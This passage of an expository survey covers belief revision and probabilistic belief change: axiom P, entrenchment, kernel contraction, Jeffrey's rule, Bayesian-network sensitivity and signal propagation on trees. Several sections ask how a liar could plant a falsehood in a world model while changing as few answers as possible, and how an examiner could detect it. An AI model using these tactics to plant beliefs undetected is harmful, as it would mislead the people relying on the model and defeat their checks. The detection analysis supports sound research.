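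Delgrande and Peppas, in *Incorporating Relevance in Epistemic States in Belief Revision*, make this objection with the example of a party that you believe Alice and Bob both attended. Learning that Alice wasn't there should make you doubt that Bob was if they are a couple who always go out together, but not if they are strangers. The belief set is the same in both cases, and axiom P preserves the belief that Bob was there even when they are a couple.

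The protection disappears if the believer treats the link as more basic than the beliefs it connects. Makinson allows for this by letting the believer mark certain beliefs as special and keeping all the letters of a marked belief in one group. If S → Q is marked, the finest splitting allowed is {P}, {Q, S}, {R}. The news now shares a group with S, so S is no longer guaranteed to survive. If the believer keeps the link, not-Q and S → Q together imply not-S, so the believer concludes that the boss was not at work.

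S also loses its protection if the believer believes only that "the boss was at work if and only if the boss approved a hotel bill" and has no separate opinion about either claim. Q, R and S then form one group, and what the believer thinks about S depends on Q.

Choosing a vocabulary can have the same effect as marking a link. Parikh's children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to a film together, and he believes that neither is home. With one letter for each child, the belief set splits into "Vikram is not home" and "Uma is not home". If he learns that Uma is home, axiom P requires him to keep believing that Vikram is not. If he instead uses one letter for "both are home or neither is" and another for "Uma is home", the same belief set splits into "both are home or neither is" and "Uma is not home". When he learns that Uma is home, he keeps the first belief and concludes that Vikram is home too.

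*Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders* (Haldimann and Beierle, 2022) shows that recoding can uncover splittings that the original vocabulary hides, and proposes a version of axiom P that covers all of them. In the example of the children, that version would require Parikh to believe both that Vikram is home and that he isn't. Someone still has to decide which statements are basic, as in Miller's weather example.

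### Which beliefs go last

A belief's entrenchment is how reluctant the believer is to give it up. Gärdenfors and Makinson worked out the theory in 1988. A consequence is at least as entrenched as the sentence it follows from, because you can't give up the consequence and keep the sentence. An "and" statement is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of its two parts. Sentences the believer does not accept are the least entrenched, and only logical truths are the most entrenched.

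After learning A, a believer keeps a belief B if "not-A or B" is more entrenched than not-A. Let H be "Saturnia is hot" and C be "Urania is cold". The believer learns that H and C are not both true, so not-A is "H and C". Since "(H and C) or H" is equivalent to H, the believer keeps H if H is more entrenched than "H and C". "H and C" is as entrenched as the weaker of H and C, so H survives exactly when it is more entrenched than C. If H and C are equally entrenched, the believer gives up both.

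The belief set alone therefore does not determine the outcome. Friedman and Halpern (1999), in *Belief Revision*, criticise AGM for treating revision as if it did. Two people can believe the same sentences, hear the same news and end up with different beliefs because one trusts reports from Saturnia and the other trusts reports from Urania.

### Every argument for a belief

Another approach keeps track of where beliefs come from. It uses a belief base, a finite list of explicitly held sentences from which the believer derives everything else. In 1994 Sven Ove Hansson described kernel contraction, a way of removing a belief from such a base. The method finds every minimal set of listed sentences that implies the belief. Each of these sets is a kernel, and removing any one of its sentences stops the rest from implying the belief. The method therefore removes at least one sentence from every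 kernel.

Suppose somebody wants a world model to stop believing that the companion was in Lyon on at least one day from Monday to Wednesday. Its base contains these six sentences:

- The hotel bill is genuine.
- If the hotel bill is genuine, the companion was in Lyon on Monday.
- The train ticket is genuine.
- If the train ticket is genuine, the companion was in Lyon on Tuesday.
- The client's email is genuine.
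- If the client's email is genuine, the companion was in Lyon on Wednesday.

Each document and the conditional about it form a kernel. The three kernels share no members, so at least three of the six sentences must go. There are eight ways to remove exactly three, because one of the two sentences in each kernel must go.

Now suppose all the evidence comes from one diary. The base contains "the diary is genuine" and three conditionals, one for each day. There are still three kernels, but "the diary is genuine" belongs to all of them, so removing that one sentence is enough. If the diary supports Monday and Tuesday while the client's email supports Wednesday, at least two sentences must be removed.

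The number of listed sentences that must be removed to give up a belief is therefore the size of the smallest set that includes a member of every kernel, which computer scientists call a minimum hitting set. The number of arguments for the belief is a poor predictor of this size. A fact supported by a hundred arguments can be easy to falsify if they all depend on one source.

The revision that removes the fewest sentences from the base can still change the most answers. Suppose the diary also supports a hundred beliefs about other weeks. Giving up "the diary is genuine" removes only one sentence, but those hundred beliefs lose their support along with the beliefs about the three days in Lyon. Giving up the three conditionals instead removes more sentences but leaves the hundred beliefs supported. A liar who wants to change as few answers as possible should therefore say that the diary is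 wrong about those three days, not that it is a forgery.

Aravanis and colleagues connect these arguments with entrenchment. They divide a belief set into units, one for each group with any content in the set's finest splitting, and find the minimal sets of units whose removal would leave a sentence without support. One sentence is better supported than another if every such set for the first contains a smaller such set for the second. For example, someone who believes that Barbara is rich and that Susan is beautiful has two separate grounds for "Barbara is rich or Susan is beautiful" and only one for "Barbara is rich". Aravanis and colleagues prove that for a belief set that answers every question, the weak form of axiom P is equivalent to making better-supported sentences more entrenched.

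### Beliefs that do not split

Axiom P protects no beliefs when all the letters fall into one group. Delgrande and Peppas give the example of believing that Daphne has a Honda or an iPhone. This belief does not split, so if you learn that she drives something else, axiom P does not protect your beliefs about her phone.

They also doubt that a rich language ever splits into separate topics. Even a particular bird in Canada and the philosopher Plato, which seem unrelated, are connected, because working out that Plato is not a bird requires a chain of beliefs linking "human" with "bird". Parikh mentions a related difficulty raised by the logician Sam Buss. Once a language can express that two names refer to the same thing, two sentences can contradict each other even if they share only logical words, because one can imply that exactly two things exist and the other that at least three do.

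If these doubts are right, a broad world model may be one enormous group, but even then a falsehood need not force a near-total rewrite. Suppose somebody believes that a hundred lamps are on the same circuit, so that they are either all on or all off. These beliefs form a single group. The believer then learns that lamps 1 and 2 are in different states. Axiom P permits the trivial update, which changes what the believer thinks about all 4,950 pairs of lamps. But the believer could also decide that lamp 1 is faulty and that the other 99 still match, which changes only the 99 pairs that include lamp 1, or 2% of the total. No consistent repair changes fewer, because none of the other 98 lamps can match both lamp 1 and lamp 2.

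Logicians have also tried to protect irrelevant beliefs when the beliefs can't be split into separate parts. Delgrande and Peppas let the believer declare what is irrelevant to what, and under which conditions. For example, if Alice and Bob are strangers, the believer can declare that whether she is at a party has no bearing on whether he is. The believer then keeps any belief declared irrelevant to the news. This handles the couple, the strangers and Daphne's phone, but it requires the believer to already know which facts are connected, which is the hardest thing to find out for a large world model.

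Aravanis (2023) instead defines relevance between individual sentences, so that it also applies to belief sets that don't split. The earlier *Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) did this for news that the world has changed, as opposed to news that a belief was wrong. In a standard example, either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If you learn that the book isn't there, you conclude that the magazine is. But if a robot makes sure the book is on the floor, you should not conclude that the magazine is now on the table. Aravanis updates each possible state separately and changes only what the news is about, so the beliefs don't need to split. A falsehood about how things have been all along is like news that a belief was wrong, and for that kind of news the ties between beliefs still matter.

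### Revising more than once

AGM describes a single revision, but a world model may have to take in one falsehood after another. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates in the 1990s to deal with this. They imagine meeting a woman who seems smart and rich. If evidence first suggests that she isn't smart and then that she is after all, your opinion about her wealth should not change, although AGM allows it to.

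Their second postulate states that if later news contradicts earlier news, you should end up believing what you would have believed without the earlier news. A variant of their example shows that this conflicts with axiom P. You believe that the woman is smart and rich, then learn that she is neither, and later learn that she is smart after all. By axiom P, news about her intelligence does not affect your beliefs about her wealth, so you still believe that she isn't rich. But the latest news contradicts the report that she is neither smart nor rich, so by the second postulate you should ignore that report and believe that she is rich.

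Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020), in *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision*, prove that the conflict arises with any finite number of letters and for every belief set that splits. Axiom P gives the more sensible answer in this variant, because the later news overturned only half of the earlier report. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (2025) reports a similar objection to the second postulate. If you learn that an adder and another component both work, and then learn that the other component doesn't, you should still believe that the adder works.

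To keep track of repeated revisions, logicians rank all possible states by plausibility. The believer accepts whatever is true in all the most plausible states. When news arrives, the believer moves to the most plausible states in which it is true. The revision methods that work this way are exactly those that satisfy all eight AGM postulates. Kern-Isberner and Brewka, in *Strong Syntax Splitting for Iterated Belief Revision*, extended splitting from belief sets to these rankings. Hahn, Kern-Isberner and colleagues (2025) study how to revise each part of a ranking separately and then merge the results. They note that how to merge them isn't obvious, since the separate rankings don't determine how a small surprise in one part compares with a small surprise in another.

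Other recent work applies splitting to rules of thumb, such as "birds usually fly". Suppose the believer also holds that birds usually have wings, and that penguins are birds that don't usually fly. A well-known method called system Z treats penguins as exceptional birds and therefore does not conclude that they have wings. The exception about flying has blocked an unrelated rule about wings, which logicians call the drowning problem.

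Ordinary splitting can't fix this, because the rule about flying and the rule about wings both mention birds. *Conditional Syntax and Semantic Splittings of Strongly and Weakly Consistent Belief Bases* (Beierle, Spiegel and colleagues) uses a more general kind, conditional syntax splitting, which lets the parts share some propositional letters. System Z fails to respect it. *c-Core closure and syntax splitting for conditional belief bases* (Wilhelm, Kern-Isberner and Beierle, 2026) presents a method that respects it and avoids the drowning problem. *Broadening the Applicability of Conditional Syntax Splitting* (Spiegel, Haldimann and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to more sets of rules. Conditional syntax splitting is more useful for a world model than Parikh's original splitting, because almost every topic in a world model shares some words with others.

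### Finding the revised beliefs

Even when a small repair exists, the believer has to find it. Suppose that instead of Saturnia and Urania there are twenty such pairs of countries, and the believer learns that in each pair exactly one of the two original beliefs is true. There are 2^20 (more than a million) ways to choose which beliefs to keep. The believer can settle the pairs one by one if they are unrelated, but if further beliefs connect them, a choice about one pair may rule out choices about others.

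Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob worked out in 1992 how hard it is to decide whether a given sentence follows from the revised beliefs. No fast method is known even for checking whether a list of sentences is consistent. For most of the revision methods they studied, deciding what follows is harder still. The problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so even a computer that could check consistency instantly would have no known fast way to solve it. The problem is easier with Mukesh Dalal's method, which moves to the states that differ from the old ones in the fewest letters. A computer with instant consistency checks would then need only a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

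Writing down the revised beliefs can also be difficult. Marco Cadoli, Francesco Donini, Paolo Liberatore and Marco Schaerf asked how long the shortest description of them must be. The length stays manageable for some methods, but for others it can grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the old beliefs and the news, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. One simple method drops every listed belief that some maximal consistent selection leaves out. Its result is never longer than the old list plus the news, but in the example of the twenty pairs it drops all forty original beliefs, even though the news implies that half of them are true.

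These results describe the worst case, and many real revisions are easy. As Parikh noted, revision is much easier when the letters can be split into separate groups. A thousand letters in a single group give 2^1000 possible states, far too many to list. If they split into a hundred groups of ten, each group has only 1,024 states, and the believer only has to examine the groups the news is about.

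## How a change in one probability shifts the others

AGM doesn't use probabilities, but a world model's answers are probabilities. The logicians' results could be carried over by treating a statement as accepted if its probability is high enough, but the accepted statements can then be inconsistent. In a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing, so with a threshold of 0.95 the model would accept that each ticket will lose, although one of them must win. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the set of accepted statements contains all its logical consequences only under demanding conditions. For example, if the strongest accepted statement is true in a thousand possible states, its probability must be above 1000/1001. Working with the probabilities themselves is simpler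 and gives a more definite answer than AGM does.

### Jeffrey's rule

In ordinary Bayesian updating, you learn that E is true and replace the probability of every other statement A with P(A given E). But the probability of a shaded proposition usually moves from one uncertain value to another, as when the business trip went from 0.05 to 0.90. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such changes in 1957. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, give the example of a radio listener who knows that either Olivier or Gielgud is about to read Shakespeare. On hearing the voice, the listener thinks it is probably Olivier but could not list the vocal features that point to him. Ordinary updating doesn't apply here because no statement has become certain.

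If the probability of E moves from p to q, Jeffrey's rule gives every statement A the new probability

P′(A) = P(A given E) × q + P(A given not-E) × (1 − q).

The rule assumes that every probability conditional on E, or on not-E, stays the same. The "changed belief" row in the business trip table follows this rule. In *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (1992), Goldszmidt and Pearl derived a counterpart of the rule for the plausibility rankings that logicians use for repeated revision.

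### The size of the shift

Suppose a world model gives a 0.3 probability that a pipe in a basement is leaking. The probability that the leak alarm is sounding is 0.9 if there is a leak and 0.1 if there isn't, so the overall probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If somebody falsely lowers the probability of a leak to 0.1, then by Jeffrey's rule the probability that the alarm is sounding falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

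To get a general formula, write the old and new probabilities of A side by side:

P(A) = P(A given E) × p + P(A given not-E) × (1 − p)

P′(A) = P(A given E) × q + P(A given not-E) × (1 − q)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

P′(A) − P(A) = (q − p) × [P(A given E) − P(A given not-E)].

The term in brackets is the dependence strength of A on E, which measures how much the probability of A differs depending on whether E is true. For the alarm, it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The shading lowered the probability of E by 0.2, so the probability of the alarm falls by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, from 0.34 to 0.18.

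An answer counts towards reach only if it moves by more than the threshold t. Under the formula, this happens when its dependence strength, ignoring the sign, is greater than t divided by the size of the shading. With a threshold of 0.01 and a shading of 0.2, the cut-off is 0.05, so a thousand answers that each have a dependence strength of 0.04 on the leak add nothing to reach. A smaller shading raises the cut-off. If somebody shades the leak only from 0.3 to 0.28, the cut-off is 0.5.

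No dependence strength can be greater than 1, so no unconditional answer moves further than E itself. This makes it easy to hide a rare danger. If the honest probability of a leak is 0.02 and somebody lowers it to 0.001, no other unconditional answer moves by more than 0.019, and only those with a dependence strength above about 0.53 move by more than the threshold of 0.01.

Conditional probabilities can change much more than unconditional ones. With an honest 0.02 chance of a leak, the probability of a leak given that the alarm is sounding is about 0.16. After the shading, it is about 0.01. The formula still works under a condition B if every term is conditional on B. The change in P(A given B) is then the change in P(E given B) times the dependence strength of A on E among the cases where B is true. An examiner who wants to catch a shaded risk should therefore ask the model for the probability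 of that risk given that the warning signs are present.

### A limit on every answer

A change from 0.02 to 0.001 is drastic, but the difference in probability is only 0.019. Log-odds show the size of the change better. The odds of a statement with probability p are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of its odds. In the first example, falsely lowering the leak's probability from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers its log-odds by about 1.35, from −0.85 to −2.20. The alarm's log-odds fall by about 0.85, from −0.66 to −1.52.

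Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche proved that under Jeffrey's rule, no other answer's log-odds ever move further than those of E. *A distance measure for bounding probabilistic belief change* (2002) defines a distance between two sets of probabilities and uses it to bound how far any answer can move.

Lowering the probability of a leak from 0.3 to 0.1 multiplies the probability of every possible state with a leak by 0.1/0.3 = 1/3, and that of every state without one by 0.9/0.7 = 9/7. The odds of a statement are the total probability of the states where it is true divided by the total for the states where it is false. Each total changes by a factor between 1/3 and 9/7, so the odds can change by a factor of at most (9/7)/(1/3), or about 3.86, and the log-odds by at most 1.35. For a conditional answer, the same argument applies to the states in which the condition is true. Some answers reach the limit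 exactly. For example, the probability of a leak given the alarm falls from 0.79 to 0.50, a change of 1.35 in log-odds.

Because of this limit, answers already close to 0 or 1 can move only slightly. When the leak moves from 0.3 to 0.1, an answer below 0.0035 or above 0.9965 moves by less than 0.01, however closely it is tied to the leak. But an answer of 0.001 could still almost quadruple, so an examiner who cares about small risks would do better to set the threshold in log-odds.

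Jeffrey's rule gives the leak a probability of 0.1 while staying as close as possible to the honest probabilities by Chan and Darwiche's measure. But it doesn't necessarily change the fewest answers on a particular list. Suppose the liar has lowered the leak to 0.1 but wants to keep the alarm at its honest value of 0.34. Applying Jeffrey's rule again to raise the alarm from 0.18 to 0.34 also pushes the leak back up to about 0.18. To keep the leak at 0.1 and the alarm at 0.34, the liar must change how the alarm depends on the leak, for instance by raising the chance of a false alarm from 0.10 to about 0.28.

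Diaconis and Zabell prove that two successive probability changes give the same result in either order if and only if neither change alters the probabilities that the other sets. In their example, four defendants are equally likely to be a thief. Two are women, and one woman and one man are left-handed. One piece of evidence raises the probability that the thief is left-handed to 0.8, and another raises the probability that the thief is a woman to 0.7. The left-handed woman ends up with a probability of 0.56 whichever evidence comes first, because handedness and sex were independent among the four. The leak and the alarm are not independent, so a liar can't adjust their probabilities one at a time, because changing the second would also change the first.

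### When the links change too

Whether Jeffrey's rule applies can depend on why the probability of E changed. If the leak becomes less likely because a plumber has inspected the pipes, the alarm is as reliable as before, and the rule gives 0.18 for the alarm's probability. If the leak becomes less likely because a technician reports that the alarm often sounds when the pipes are dry, the chance of a false alarm must rise. If that chance rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the alarm's probability is 0.27.

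You cannot determine mathematically whether the conditional probabilities stay unchanged when one probability shifts. Diaconis and Zabell say a person has to check or accept the assumption that they do at each step. Jeffrey himself denied that it always holds, according to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*. Leitgeb and Pettigrew argue that beliefs should be as accurate as possible, and show that Jeffrey's rule violates this norm unless the assumption holds.

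It can also be unclear how to use a reported probability. Suppose a neighbour hears about the basement and puts the chance of a leak at 0.1. If that figure is meant to replace the model's estimate of 0.3, Jeffrey's rule applies and the alarm's probability is 0.18. If it is instead new evidence, nine times as likely to turn up without a leak as with one, the model should combine it with the 0.3. The probability of a leak then falls to about 0.05 and that of the alarm to 0.14. Statisticians call this virtual evidence. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) reports experiments in which confusing such interpretations led to vastly different results.

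Someone who has both the honest and the shaded probabilities can check whether a liar altered any links by dividing each state's new probability by its old one. If the liar shaded only the probability of a leak, the ratio is 1/3 for every state with a leak and 9/7 for every state without one. Any other ratio means something else has changed.

### What the graph rules out

The shift formula requires the dependence strength of every answer, and a large world model has far too many to list. A Bayesian network makes the task manageable. It is a diagram with arrows to each variable from the variables that directly influence it, and a table giving each variable's probabilities for every combination of those influences' values. Chan and Darwiche use a small network about a building in *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2002). In it, fire causes smoke, fire or tampering can set off the alarm, the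 alarm makes people leave, and their leaving leads to a report.

The arrows alone show that some answers cannot move. The test for this, due to Judea Pearl, is called d-separation. It looks at every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and checks whether something blocks it:

- The alarm influences the report through people leaving. Once you know whether people are leaving, the alarm gives you no more information about the report, so the path is blocked.
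- Fire is a common cause of smoke and the alarm. Once you know whether there is a fire, smoke gives you no more information about the alarm.
- Fire and tampering have the alarm as a common effect. This path is blocked until you learn something about the alarm or one of its consequences, and then it opens.

If every path between two variables is blocked, the dependence strength is zero whatever numbers are in the tables. If a path is open, the answer may move by an amount that depends on those numbers, and influences along different paths may cancel.

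Two independent causes can become dependent once their common effect is observed. In Chan and Darwiche's network, the chance of fire is 0.01 and the chance of tampering is 0.02. If someone falsely raises the chance of fire to 0.10, the chance of tampering stays at 0.02. But the chance of tampering given that the alarm has gone off falls from 0.63 to 0.14, because fire is now a much better explanation for the alarm. An examiner who asked only for the unconditional chance of tampering would conclude that it had nothing to do with fire.

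Parikh's splitting would protect a belief about tampering from a change in the belief about fire only if no belief connected the two, even indirectly through the alarm. A network is more precise because it records which facts are irrelevant to which, and under what conditions, much as Delgrande and Peppas asked the believer to declare. That record is accurate only if someone draws the network's arrows correctly.

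### Believing and intervening

Changing the model's belief about the alarm has different consequences from changing the alarm itself. Suppose somebody falsely raises the alarm's probability from 0.03 to 0.50, and the model revises its other answers by Jeffrey's rule. Now suppose instead that an engineer disconnects the alarm from its sensors and wires it to a coin toss, and the model includes this change. The alarm has a probability of 0.50 in both cases. The table compares the two cases, using values calculated from the numbers in Chan and Darwiche's network.

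| | Honest | Belief in fire raised to 0.10 | Belief in alarm raised to 0.50 | Alarm wired to a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Tampering | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Smoke | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Alarm | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| People leaving | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Report | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

A stronger belief in the alarm raises the probabilities of its causes, its effects, and smoke, which is neither. The engineer's intervention changes only the probabilities of the alarm and its effects, because a coin toss is not evidence about fire. With a threshold of 0.05, the changed belief has a reach of six and the intervention has a reach of three.

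A liar can take advantage of this difference. Someone who falsely claims that the alarm went off can say a caretaker was testing it instead of inventing a fire. They can then still answer honestly about fire, tampering and smoke. But this story changes the link between the alarm and its causes, which shows up in conditional answers. The chance of fire given the alarm is 0.37 in the honest model, but 0.01 if the alarm depends on a coin toss.

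The direction of the arrows matters only for interventions. If two networks give the same probability to every possible state, Jeffrey's rule changes their answers in the same way, even if their arrows point in opposite directions. A changed belief therefore shifts the other probabilities by the same amount whether or not the model represents cause and effect correctly.

### Which numbers matter

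Engineers who build Bayesian networks often have to guess the probabilities in the tables, so they want to know how much a wrong one would matter. This is similar to asking how far a falsehood spreads, although the wrong probability may describe either a belief or a link between beliefs.

Chan and Darwiche's limit covers this case too. They prove that if you change one number in the table of a yes-or-no variable, no answer's log-odds move further than the log-odds of that number, whatever the network looks like. In their example, there is a report of people leaving the building but no smoke, and the chance of tampering given this evidence is 0.50. Raising the initial chance of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 raises this answer to 0.65. The answer moves about nine times as far as the number, but the log-odds of both move by 0.616. The limit also guarantees, without further calculation, that the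 chance of fire, which was 0.029, will end up between 0.016 and 0.053. It falls to 0.021.

A tiny falsehood changes an answer most when the answer is near 0.5 and depends on probabilities near 0 or 1. Suppose one statement has a probability of 0.001, an independent one has a probability of 0.999, and you learn that they are either both true or both false. The two possibilities are equally likely, so each statement now has a probability of 0.5. If somebody had rounded 0.001 down to zero, you would instead conclude that both statements are certainly false.

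A liar can also reach a target probability by changing several numbers slightly instead of one number a lot, which can lower the limit on how far other answers move. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2004), Chan and Darwiche consider an example in which evidence of smoke and people leaving makes the chance of tampering 2.87%. Someone could lower this to 2.5% by cutting the chance that tampering alone sets off the alarm from 85% to 67.7%, which could move the log-odds of other answers by up to 0.995. Changing all the numbers in the alarm's table a little achieves the same reduction and lowers that limit to 0.445.

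These limits describe the worst case. To see what happens in practice, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues corrupted a network for diagnosing liver and bile diseases (*Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, 1996). The full network had 365 variables, too many for exact calculation, so they extracted three smaller networks with 42, 146 and 245 variables. They used the full network to generate artificial patients and revealed each patient's findings in five stages, from the first complaints to biopsies.

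They then added random noise to the log-odds of the probabilities in the tables. At the lowest of the three noise levels, a probability of 0.8 would typically end up between 0.29 and 0.98. They corrupted three kinds of probability separately: how common each disease is, how often it causes each finding, and how often a finding appears without any listed cause. They made ten noisy copies for each combination of network, noise level and kind of probability. Including the three originals, this gave them 273 networks, on which they ran 291,200 diagnoses.

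Without noise, the networks gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.978 once all the findings were in. More noise consistently made the diagnoses worse, but by surprisingly little given how badly it had corrupted the numbers. Noise in the links from diseases to findings did the most damage. Henrion and colleagues concluded that knowing which diseases and findings are connected matters more than knowing exactly how strong the connections are. One of their explanations is that most diagnoses are close to certain when there is plenty of evidence. Chan and Darwiche's limit shows why probabilities that close to certainty hardly change.

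Kipersztok and Wang (2001), however, argue in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities* that comparisons using this kind of noise may be valid only while the noisy values cluster around a single peak. At all three of Henrion and colleagues' noise levels, the noisy values cluster near 0 and 1. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* tested another diagnostic network by adding noise directly to the probabilities, and concluded that the numbers are crucial and that experts should supply them. Henrion and colleagues themselves warn that networks for prediction may be more sensitive than those for diagnosis.

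Their results are also weaker evidence about how far a change spreads than they seem, because each result is an average, over many patients, of the probability given to the correct diagnosis. Their example of the effect of averaging has two imaginary systems diagnosing patients who each have a 0.7 chance of a disease. One system always answers 0.7. The other answers 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, which also averages 0.7. Both systems give the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.58, although every answer from the second is wrong by 0.3.

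## When influence fades, adds up or leaves traces

An average can hide large errors in individual answers, as it did for the two imaginary diagnostic systems. But changes too small to notice in any one answer can also be obvious in many answers taken together. To see when this happens, we can follow a falsehood from one statement to those that depend on it directly, and then to those that depend on it only through others.

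### Chains and trees

Suppose an aircraft makes a series of flights, and each has a 0.75 chance of leaving late if the previous flight left late and a 0.25 chance if it left on time. The dependence strength is the difference between these chances, 0.5. The third flight depends on the first only through the second. If the first is late, the chance that the third is late is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. If the first is on time, the chance is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. The difference is 0.25, or 0.5 × 0.5. Dependence strengths always multiply along a chain like this.

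Now somebody falsely raises the probability that the first flight is late from 0.5 to 0.7. This 0.2 increase moves the second flight's answer by 0.1 and the third's by 0.05, halving at each step. With a threshold of 0.01, the falsehood changes four answers besides the first.

Flights also share crews, gates and connecting passengers, so one delay can cause several others. If each flight can delay three later ones, the links form a tree. An answer at a given distance changes by exactly as much as it would in the chain, but there are more answers at that distance.

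| Steps from the first flight | Change in each answer | Answers in the chain | Three branches | Five branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 9 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 1 | 27 | 125 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 1 | 81 | 625 |
| 5 | 0.00625 | below threshold | below threshold | below threshold |
| Total above 0.01 | | 4 | 120 | 780 |

In general, if the shading is d and the dependence strength is s, an answer k steps away moves by d × s^k. This is greater than the threshold t as long as k is less than log(d/t) / log(1/s). In the example that is log 20 / log 2, or about 4.3, so the falsehood gets through four levels. If each node has b branches and K is the last level the falsehood gets through, it changes b + b² + … + b^K answers. (Somebody who shades a flight in the middle of the tree also moves answers about earlier flights and their other branches. If every flight has an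 honest probability of 0.5, this raises the totals to 160 and 936.)

The strength of the links can matter far more than the number of branches. With a strength of 0.2, the falsehood spreads only one level, so it changes three answers in a tree with three branches per node and five in a tree with five. With a strength of 0.9, it spreads 28 levels, changing 28 answers in a chain but about 34 trillion in the three-branch tree.

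Adding levels beyond the Kth doesn't change any more answers. A ten-level tree has 88,572 flights after the first if there are three branches and about 12.2 million if there are five. With a strength of 0.5, the falsehood changes more answers in the larger tree but a smaller share of them (0.006%, compared with 0.14% in the smaller tree).

### Many small changes together

The tenth level of the tree with five branches has 9,765,625 flights. The shading changes the answer about each flight by less than 0.0002, so an examiner who asked about them one at a time would notice nothing. But the answer to whether most of them will leave late would change by at least 0.05.

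This follows from a theorem in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000). A random yes or no spreads from the root of a tree, with a fixed chance of reversal at each link, and the paper analyzes how well someone who sees only a distant level can guess the root. Biologists face the same problem when they infer an ancestor's traits from those of its descendants. The guesser's advantage is the chance of guessing right minus the chance of guessing wrong. It equals the greatest dependence strength on the root that any question about that level can have, including questions about many flights at once. Multiplying it by the size of the shading therefore gives the most that any answer about that level can move.

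Whether the advantage survives depends on how fast the signal grows relative to the noise. If the first flight is late, late flights at level k outnumber punctual ones by (b × s)^k on average, which is the signal. If the flights at that level varied independently, the noise in this difference would typically be about the square root of their number, b^(k/2). The ratio of signal to noise would then be (b × s²)^(k/2), which shrinks towards zero as k increases if b × s² is less than 1 and grows if it is greater than 1. Even when the ratio grows, the guess never becomes certain, because flights that share an earlier delay don't vary independently, and their shared fluctuations grow as fast as the signal.

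Information about the root survives at great depth only if the number of branches times the squared dependence strength exceeds 1, which is called the Kesten–Stigum threshold. This product is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 for the first tree and 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 for the second. At the tenth level of the first tree, a late first flight produces an average surplus of 58 late flights, but the surplus typically varies by about 409. In the second tree, the average surplus is 9,537 and the typical variation is about 15,600.

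Evans and colleagues find a lower bound on the advantage by treating the tree as an electrical circuit. With five branches, the resistance between the root and any level is less than 0.75 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 3, so the advantage is at least 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Someone who guesses the root by going with the majority at any level will therefore be right at least 62.5% of the time. A shading of 0.2 moves the answer about the majority by at least 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

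With three branches, the square of the advantage is at most 2 × 0.75^k, so from level 24 onwards no answer moves by more than 0.01. This holds even for a question about all 282 billion flights at level 24 together.

In the tree with three branches, an unusual pattern at a distant level could still be strong evidence about the first flight. If every flight at that level left late, the first flight was late with a probability of at least 0.94, whatever the depth. This kind of influence requires only that b × s exceed 1, and here it is 1.5. Such a pattern hardly ever occurs by chance, so it barely helps a guesser on average, but a liar could create one by pushing every distant answer in the same direction.

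The examiner also needs a good way to combine the answers. Biologists often use parsimony, which chooses the ancestors' traits that require the fewest changes along the tree. Evans and colleagues report that in a tree with two branches per node, parsimony gives no information about the root at great depth when the dependence strength is 0.75 or less. Taking the majority answer still works for any strength above about 0.71.

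*Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026) confirms that the threshold is exact for yes-or-no statements on regular trees. It is not always exact for statements with more than two possible answers, such as which airport a delay started at. Mossel and Peres prove in *Information flow on trees* that below the threshold, the number of times each answer occurs at a distant level eventually reveals nothing about the root. In some cases, the arrangement of those answers still provides information about the root.

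### Loops and near-certain links

In a tree, only one path joins any two statements, but most networks of facts have loops, so a falsehood can arrive by several routes. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, prove a limit that covers these networks too. It uses the largest difference in each variable's probabilities between any two settings of its direct influences. For a yes-or-no variable with one direct influence, this is the dependence strength, ignoring the sign. Suppose each variable is kept with a probability equal to that difference and deleted otherwise. The chance that an unbroken path of influence still leads from the shaded statement to a group of others is an upper limit on how much any question about the group can depend on the shaded statement.

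For example, a leak has a 0.5 chance of setting off an alarm and, independently, a 0.5 chance of leaving a damp patch. Neither happens without a leak. A caretaker calls a plumber with probability 0.75 after noticing at least one sign, and with probability 0.25 otherwise. If the alarm were the only sign, the dependence strength of the call on the leak would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With both, a leak has a 0.75 chance of producing at least one sign, so the dependence strength is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. This equals the limit that Polyanskiy and Wu's method gives. They also prove a cruder limit, which multiplies the strengths along each route and adds the results, giving 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 here.

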